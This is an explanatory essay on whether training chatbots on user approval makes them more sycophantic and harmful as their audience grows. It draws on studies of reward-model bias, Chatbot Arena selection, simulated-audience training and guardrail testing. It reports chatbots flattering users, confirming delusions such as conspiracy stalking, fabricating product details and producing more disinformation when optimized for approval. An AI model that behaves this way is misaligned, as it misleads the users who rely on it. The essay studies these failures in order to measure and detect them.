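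The result depends on strong assumptions. The agent must know its environment and find the best possible plan for its objective. The value of each outcome must also be independent of the values of the other outcomes and of which outcomes are possible. If outcome values were independent of each other, a reward model couldn't judge new answers from similar ones, which is what makes it useful.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a version for groups of outcomes with the same value. They argue that the requirement remains huge if the outcomes within a group tend to be possible or impossible together. This seems doubtful for a broad group such as "the grid keeps running much as it does today," which a capable agent could bring about in almost any circumstances. If p is close to 1, the minimum is only 2.3 bits.

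The same paper has a more hopeful result for limited optimization. No matter how little information the designer can provide, some objective combined with a suitable amount of optimization pressure does better than the starting point, though the designer still has to find both. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective while the agent is in use. A company does this when it retrains on users' reactions, but if it learns only what users approve of, the new objective has the same bias as the old one.

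### How strongly ratings favor agreement

The size of the bias is an empirical question, which researchers have studied mostly through sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues, whose amplification result appeared earlier, also worked out the conditions under which human comparisons produce a reward model that favors agreement. They assume unlimited data, so random error does not affect their result.

If the reward model uses the Bradley–Terry formula and fits raters' preferences exactly, light optimization favors agreement or correction depending on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one, not on how often they prefer it. Suppose raters choose agreement 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the agreeing response is dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log-odds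 are −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections a higher average score. This happens because a few strong objections can outweigh many mild preferences. Under heavy optimization, a few agreeing responses with extremely high scores can still push the AI toward agreement.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then compared the average scores of the two groups. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Stronger optimization, through best-of-n selection with a larger n, made the chatbot agree with the user's mistake more often on these prompts and less often on the rest.

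*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) found that the preference for agreement is weak overall and often justified. The study used a language model to grade how far responses in three public datasets agreed with users' claims. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful response. Chatbot Arena contains votes from the site's users. Community Alignment contains choices from people in five countries, gathered to capture a range of values. The table shows how often people preferred the response that agreed more with the user, minus how often they preferred the one that agreed less, in percentage points.

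| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Some of the overall preference for agreement reflects cases where users were right. But it is worrying that people in Chatbot Arena preferred agreement most, by 23.4 points, when they had made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. Their preference for agreement was also stronger when the stakes were high (16.3 points) than when they were low (7.8 points). In HH-RLHF, the preference was weaker when the stakes were high (2.9 points, compared with 12.5).

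These differences suggest that the bias depends on who rates and how the company asks them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, because someone who holds a mistaken belief tends to prefer a response that shares it. When a company trains on its own users' ratings, the rater is always the person who wrote the prompt. The Chatbot Arena figure fits the conjecture, but the comparison isn't a proper test because the datasets also differ in their topics, participants and instructions.

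Even a weak preference can have a noticeable effect under strong selection. Suppose half of a chatbot's answers agree with the user, and these score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average than the rest. Choosing the highest-scoring of 4 answers raises the share that agree to 55%. Choosing from 1,000 raises it to 66%, and choosing from a million raises it to 73%.

### What people choose and what helps them

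Experiments with live chatbots show more directly what people choose. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with the 33% expected by chance. People who picked it were especially likely to say it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice. A company that trained on such choices would reward making users feel understood more than giving them useful advice. Still, 45.4% of the choices went to the other two chatbots.

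The experiments by Cheng and colleagues suggest one way that agreement does harm. Their sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in a conflict or consider their point of view. According to The Decoder, participants also wrote letters to the other person, and 75% of those who had talked to the non-sycophantic chatbot apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had talked to the sycophantic one. The letters are closer to real behavior than the intentions people reported, although an apology isn't always the right response to a conflict.

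Disagreement can help people think more accurately. *Conversing with a disagreeing LLM improves people's inaccurate predictions* reports two experiments in which 807 adults predicted the likelihood of various events, discussed their reasoning with a chatbot that either supported or criticized it, and then made a final prediction. Talking with the critical chatbot improved predictions that had started out inaccurate. Someone whose first prediction was good has less to gain from criticism, so this result doesn't show that a chatbot should always disagree.

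PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments in which people tended to see sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeing ones as highly biased. A company therefore can't expect users to mark down one-sided answers. In one experiment, people's views became more extreme mainly because the chatbot presented only one side of the facts, while they enjoyed the conversation mainly because it validated them. This suggests that a chatbot could present both sides and still keep some of the validation, but the errors of Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models show that warmth and accuracy can be hard to separate in training.

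### Agreement that users need

In many uses, people's approval of a response is a good guide to whether it benefits them. In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that training on people's preferences works well when success is immediately visible, as when a chatbot explains something clearly or writes working code. They worry mainly about conversations on relationships, moral questions and long-term goals. For these, they propose an optional mode in which the user could ask the chatbot to act as a coach and challenge them. The chatbot would have to explain its objections, and the user could overrule it.

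A company could also try to remove the bias from the reward. Shapira and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty when a response agrees with a false belief, just large enough to keep training from making such agreement more common. They prove that, of all the ways to do this, theirs changes the trained model least, as measured by KL divergence. But the method requires a detector that can recognize both the false belief and the agreement, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

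Training a model to resist users in general can also make it less likely to correct its mistakes. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish between giving up a correct answer because the user objects and correcting a wrong answer because the user supplies evidence. They trained four small open models to keep correct answers under pressure. On a fact-checking dataset, one version of Llama gave in to unsupported objections 33 percentage points less often, but became about 50 points less likely to correct a mistake when shown evidence. Three of the models showed similar trade-offs on three of four datasets. The training did not make the fourth model more resistant.

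Training on both goals together reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same internal components produce both behaviors, which may explain why it was hard to train one without changing the other. To separate them, a company needs examples labeled by whether the user was right, which a thumbs-up from that user doesn't show.

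## Does harm grow in proportion to users? The argument step by step

The claim that a chatbot gets worse for each user as its audience grows depends on five premises:

1. More users give the company more feedback.
2. The company turns the extra feedback into stronger selection.
3. No other source would have supplied that selection.
4. Stronger selection widens the gap between approval and benefit, until users are worse off.
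5. Nothing corrects the gap in time.

Premise 1 is hard to dispute. Premise 2 depends on what the company does. It could collect ratings without acting on them, although extra feedback does make it worthwhile to optimize harder. Premise 4 holds only in some cases, because users can keep benefiting while the gap widens.

Premise 3 matters because the argument is that growth causes the harm. If a company could select just as strongly with few users, its chatbot would have gone wrong even without more users. Premise 5 matters because a company that notices damage early can undo it, as OpenAI did when it rolled back the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

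### Borrowed voters

A company can get feedback from people who don't use its product. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 unreleased models on Chatbot Arena in March 2025, just before it launched Llama 4. The total was 43 including the site's separate ranking for image tasks. Meta could look at all the scores and publish only the best. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with Meta and had its own models on the site.

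The winner of such a contest may be better than the other versions or just luckier. To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, which means the higher-scoring version would win about 55% of direct comparisons between the two.

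Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap. They do overlap, since each is roughly 20 points either way, so chance could easily produce a 17-point gap. Arena also rejected a simulation in which testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, on the grounds that the researchers had chosen how much the versions differed. Arena estimates that luck adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage shrinks toward zero as new people vote on the released model.

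A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, the typical error in a score is about 6 points. The luckiest of 50 equally good versions would score about 14 points above the average, or about 2.25 times the typical error.

In its first reply, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this did not address the main problem, which is that a company can pick the best of dozens of versions and hide the rest. Arena has since said it will mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in, if the company tested more than ten models at once.

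New votes remove the luck but not the real differences between versions, and selecting on those differences is optimization pressure. Arena considers this good, since a benchmark should help companies find their best model. Suppose the true scores of 27 versions have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each version gets 3,000 votes, for a total of 81,000. The winner would be about 38 points better than a typical version. Ten times as many votes would raise that gain only to about 40 points. A company with no users of its own could therefore apply almost all the pressure possible from choosing among these versions.

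Companies can also train on data from the site. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 166,000 examples each, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples coming from Chatbot Arena. They tested each copy against the same rival model on ArenaHard, 500 difficult prompts from the site. The win rate rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% to 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement didn't carry over, but there is little sign of damage.

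Arena rightly pointed out that a language model judged these answers, so the experiment doesn't show that people would have liked them more. The experiment still shows that a modest amount of data can make a model score much higher with a particular judge.

### Simulated customers and voters

A company can also do without human raters. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts for a simulated audience. For each of 1,024 products, candidates or news stories, the model wrote two messages. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then played 20 people with different life stories, who each chose the message they preferred. The researchers trained the model on the winning messages and, in one version of the method, also on the audience's reasons.

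This took about 20,000 simulated choices per task. The selection was also weak, since picking the better of two messages amounts to only 0.19 nats of KL divergence. The table shows the share of messages that GPT-4o judged to have each problem, before and after training on both choices and reasons.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches that misrepresent the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
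| Campaign statements with populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Campaign statements with disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Posts that encourage unsafe behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| Posts with disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Nine of the ten rates rose, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. Some increases were tiny, such as the rise in Qwen's misleading sales pitches from about 9 in 1,024 to 13, while its posts with disinformation rose from about 17 to 49. A control model trained on randomly chosen messages would show how much of the change came from the audience's choices.

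The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by traits such as age, education and income, populism and misrepresentation rose again. But disinformation in campaign statements didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly.

The gain in approval carried over to real people, who compared pairs of sales pitches and preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the share in the simulation. But they never received the products. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. A buyer who received hard plastic could complain or return the watch. El and Zou suggest that training on real users might therefore produce less fabrication.

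### Ratings written by AI

For chatbots, a language model can replace the human rater. It receives a prompt, two responses and written principles, and picks the response that follows the principles better. The company then trains a reward model on these picks as if people had made them. Williams and colleagues note that developers already use simulated human feedback to train leading models. A company with no users can produce a million such ratings if it can pay for the computing.

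AI ratings don't necessarily remove the bias. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses. It sometimes preferred the response more likely to distort the user's beliefs or make a personal decision for them. El and Zou add that a simulated audience may favor writing that resembles its own. But a company can tell an AI rater to mark down flattery, which it can't do with a user pressing thumbs-up.

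### What real users add

Real users choose their own questions, and those questions change over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of Chatbot Arena prompts in Russian rose from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. Old data remain useful, though, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

Users also live with the consequences, while a simulated user can only guess at them.

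Most importantly for premise 3, a user's messages may show that they are lonely, gullible or drinking too much. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Researchers can invent vulnerable users, as Williams and colleagues did, but a company needs real users' reactions to learn what they reward.

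Premise 3 is therefore weak for broad traits such as flattery or a cheerful tone, which a company can select for with borrowed or simulated raters. It is much stronger for behavior aimed at small groups, because a company may need millions of users to get enough reactions from each group.

### Rare harms and small tests

A larger user base also makes harm easier to detect, which counts against premise 5. Suppose a new version seriously harms 1 user in 100,000. The chance that a test on n people includes at least one case is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ.

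| People using the new version | Expected cases | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 5 million | 50 | almost 100% |
| 500 million | 5,000 | almost 100% |

If a version harms 1 in 100,000 users, a company that tests it on 10,000 people will probably see nothing wrong. If the company then releases it to 500 million, it will learn about the harm from the 5,000 cases that the release causes.

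One case may not reveal a problem with the new version, because people also have crises for reasons unrelated to a chatbot. Suppose 1 user in 100,000 would have the same kind of crisis anyway, and the new version doubles that rate. By the usual sample-size rule, an A/B test needs about 2.4 million users in each arm to detect the increase, but only 40,000 in each arm to detect a one-point rise in a 50% return rate. A company can therefore be confident that people like a version long before it can detect a rare harm.

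A large service can limit the damage by releasing in stages. If it starts with 1% of its 500 million users and recognizes the harm there, about 50 people are hurt instead of 5,000. If 5,000 small services with 100,000 users each adopt the same behavior, the total is still 5,000 cases, but each company has about one and little reason to suspect its chatbot. In this respect, one large service is safer than many small ones if it looks for the harm and acts on it.

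A company can sometimes estimate a rare risk before it happens. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each test prompt was to produce a bad output, even if it usually produced a safe one. As the number of prompts grows, the riskiest prompt's probability of producing a bad output, p, tends to rise, and −ln p shrinks by about the same factor with every tenfold increase in prompts.

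For example, suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts produces the bad output once in a million tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. Then −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Two more tenfold increases in prompts, each reducing it by another third, bring it to 4.1, so the riskiest of 100,000 prompts should produce the bad output about once in 60 tries.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 prompts would be, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The method assumes that the test prompts resemble those of real users and that the company already knows which output to look for. It is better suited to forecasting outputs like instructions for making a poison than advice that slowly damages a marriage.

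### Guardrail metrics and holdout groups

A guardrail metric is one that a company uses to block a launch if it gets worse, but doesn't try to improve. For a chatbot, this could be the complaint rate, or how often the chatbot agrees with false statements in a standard set of questions. If approval rises by one point but agreement with false statements rises by five, the company holds the new version back.

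Guardrails work best for common problems that someone has thought to measure. In a small test, a guardrail on a rare harm will almost always show no significant change, so that result is not evidence of safety. Adding guardrails also creates more false alarms. If each of 20 unrelated metrics has a 5% chance of a false alarm, a harmless version will trigger at least one 64% of the time, which gives the company a reason to start ignoring alarms.

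Guardrails can also miss a slow decline. Suppose a company blocks any launch that lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points or more. Fifty launches that each lower it by 0.05 points would all pass, and accuracy would fall by 2.5 points.

A long-running holdout group can reveal this kind of decline. The company keeps a random group of users on the old version for months or years and compares them with everyone else. Sigerson and colleagues describe a Facebook experiment that sent people only the most relevant notifications. Their time on Facebook fell at first, but after a year it was higher than the comparison group's. A two-week test would have favored sending more notifications.

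Larger services can learn more from a holdout, a group of users kept on the old version. In the example of a crisis that the new version makes twice as common, a 1% holdout from 500 million users would have about 50 cases, compared with 100 at the rate among everyone else, so the difference would be clear. With 5 million users, the expected numbers would be 0.5 and 1, which are too small to reliably show a difference.

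Holdouts keep some people from getting a better product, and chatbot companies may struggle to keep an old model running. Holdouts also measure the combined effect of every change made since they began, so a company may learn that something went wrong without learning which launch caused it.

A holdout also reveals only what the company records. If a chatbot encourages a user to cut off a friend, the user may spend more time with it afterward, and a retention metric would count that as success.

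### Harms that users don't notice

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, measured how often conversations risk this kind of harm. They had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 and did not read the conversations themselves. One category, severe "reality distortion potential," covers cases where the chatbot confirms a delusion or presents invented information as fact. In some of these cases, Claude assured people that they were being stalked by a conspiracy or that they were prophets.

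These cases made up 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. The figure measures risk rather than proven harm, because the researchers usually couldn't tell what people did next. In 0.048% of conversations, they found signs that someone had adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting a supposed conspirator.

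Most of these people still held the belief when the conversation ended, so they had no reason to complain. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with signs that the person had adopted a false belief got a thumbs-up more often than average. Conversations in which people had acted against their own values got one much less often, often because the people regretted what they had done. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote for them and then felt "it wasn't me."

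More users would therefore help a company notice the regretted messages, because more people would complain. In the case of the false beliefs, though, more ratings would make the chatbot look better. These ratings don't prove that people prefer being misled, because they applied to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more skeptical answer. But they show that a company can't rely on ratings to find this problem.

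Automated review can find harm that users don't notice, and it also benefits from scale. At a rate of 0.076%, 1.5 million conversations contain about 1,100 severe cases, enough to study what they have in common, while 10,000 conversations contain about eight. But the classifier makes mistakes, and it can miss harm that builds up over months because it reviews one conversation at a time.

### More pressure or more people

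Total harm can grow even if the chatbot never changes, and so can total benefit. If a version harms 1 user in 100,000, it harms 10 people in a service with a million users and 10,000 in one with a billion. This growth comes from exposure (how many people use the chatbot), not from optimization pressure.

total harm = number of users × average harm per user

Pressure affects only the second factor, harm per user. For a rough comparison, suppose that the number of feedback comparisons, M, grows in proportion to users, that the shift in behavior grows as √(ln M), and that harm per user grows with the square of the shift, as in the earlier example of flattery. Harm per user is then proportional to ln M. If users grow 1,000-fold and M rises from a million to a billion, harm per user rises by 50%. Total harm rises 1,500-fold, with a factor of 1,000 from exposure and 1.5 from pressure.

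Pressure would matter more if the company used its extra feedback to retrain more often. In the earlier example of retraining on interaction logs, updates rose from 4 to 1,990 a year when reactions rose from 10,000 to 10 million a day. If each update moved the chatbot equally far in a harmful direction, harm per user could grow almost as fast as the user base, until fixed delays limited the number of updates.

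### Three views of how risk grows

Exposure alone supports the view that risk rises steadily with adoption. Targeting strengthens the case, because each increase in users can make another small group large enough to learn from. Sharma and colleagues also found that the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but they couldn't identify the cause. As models improve, people may have fewer ordinary failures to rate, which would make risky conversations a larger share of those they do rate.

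The view that risk levels off is more plausible for harm per user than for total harm. Once a company can measure approval accurately, extra ratings do little to improve any one decision, and a larger service can detect rarer problems. The view is weakest for harms that people don't notice. Even if harm per user levels off, the number of people harmed can keep rising as the service grows.

According to the last view, risk depends mainly on developers' choices. Meta nearly tripled the gain in hearts by changing one weight, with no additional feedback. OpenAI made another such choice when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through its service. It rejected the job because it involved election content, but El and Zou found no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract engagement.

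However, a company that limits flattery may lose users to one that doesn't, and El and Zou warn of a race to the bottom. Their experiment compared trained models with untrained ones, not companies competing over time, so it shows that developers have an incentive to allow harmful behavior but not that competition makes the behavior steadily worse. Developers also can't prevent harms they can't detect, even if they are careful.

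The evidence best supports the view that optimization pressure depends mostly on developers' choices, because Meta's hearts, the private tests on Chatbot Arena and the simulated audiences all show large changes in selection without a larger user base. Comparing services of different sizes would be a more direct test. Sharma and colleagues have published the instructions they gave their classifier, so other companies could count risky conversations in the same way. They would need to compare conversations on the same topics, since about 8% of Claude conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% of those on software. Higher rates at large services than at small ones on the same topics would suggest that scale itself makes chatbots worse for each user. If the rates varied mostly with how each company trains its models, size would matter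 mainly through the number of people exposed.
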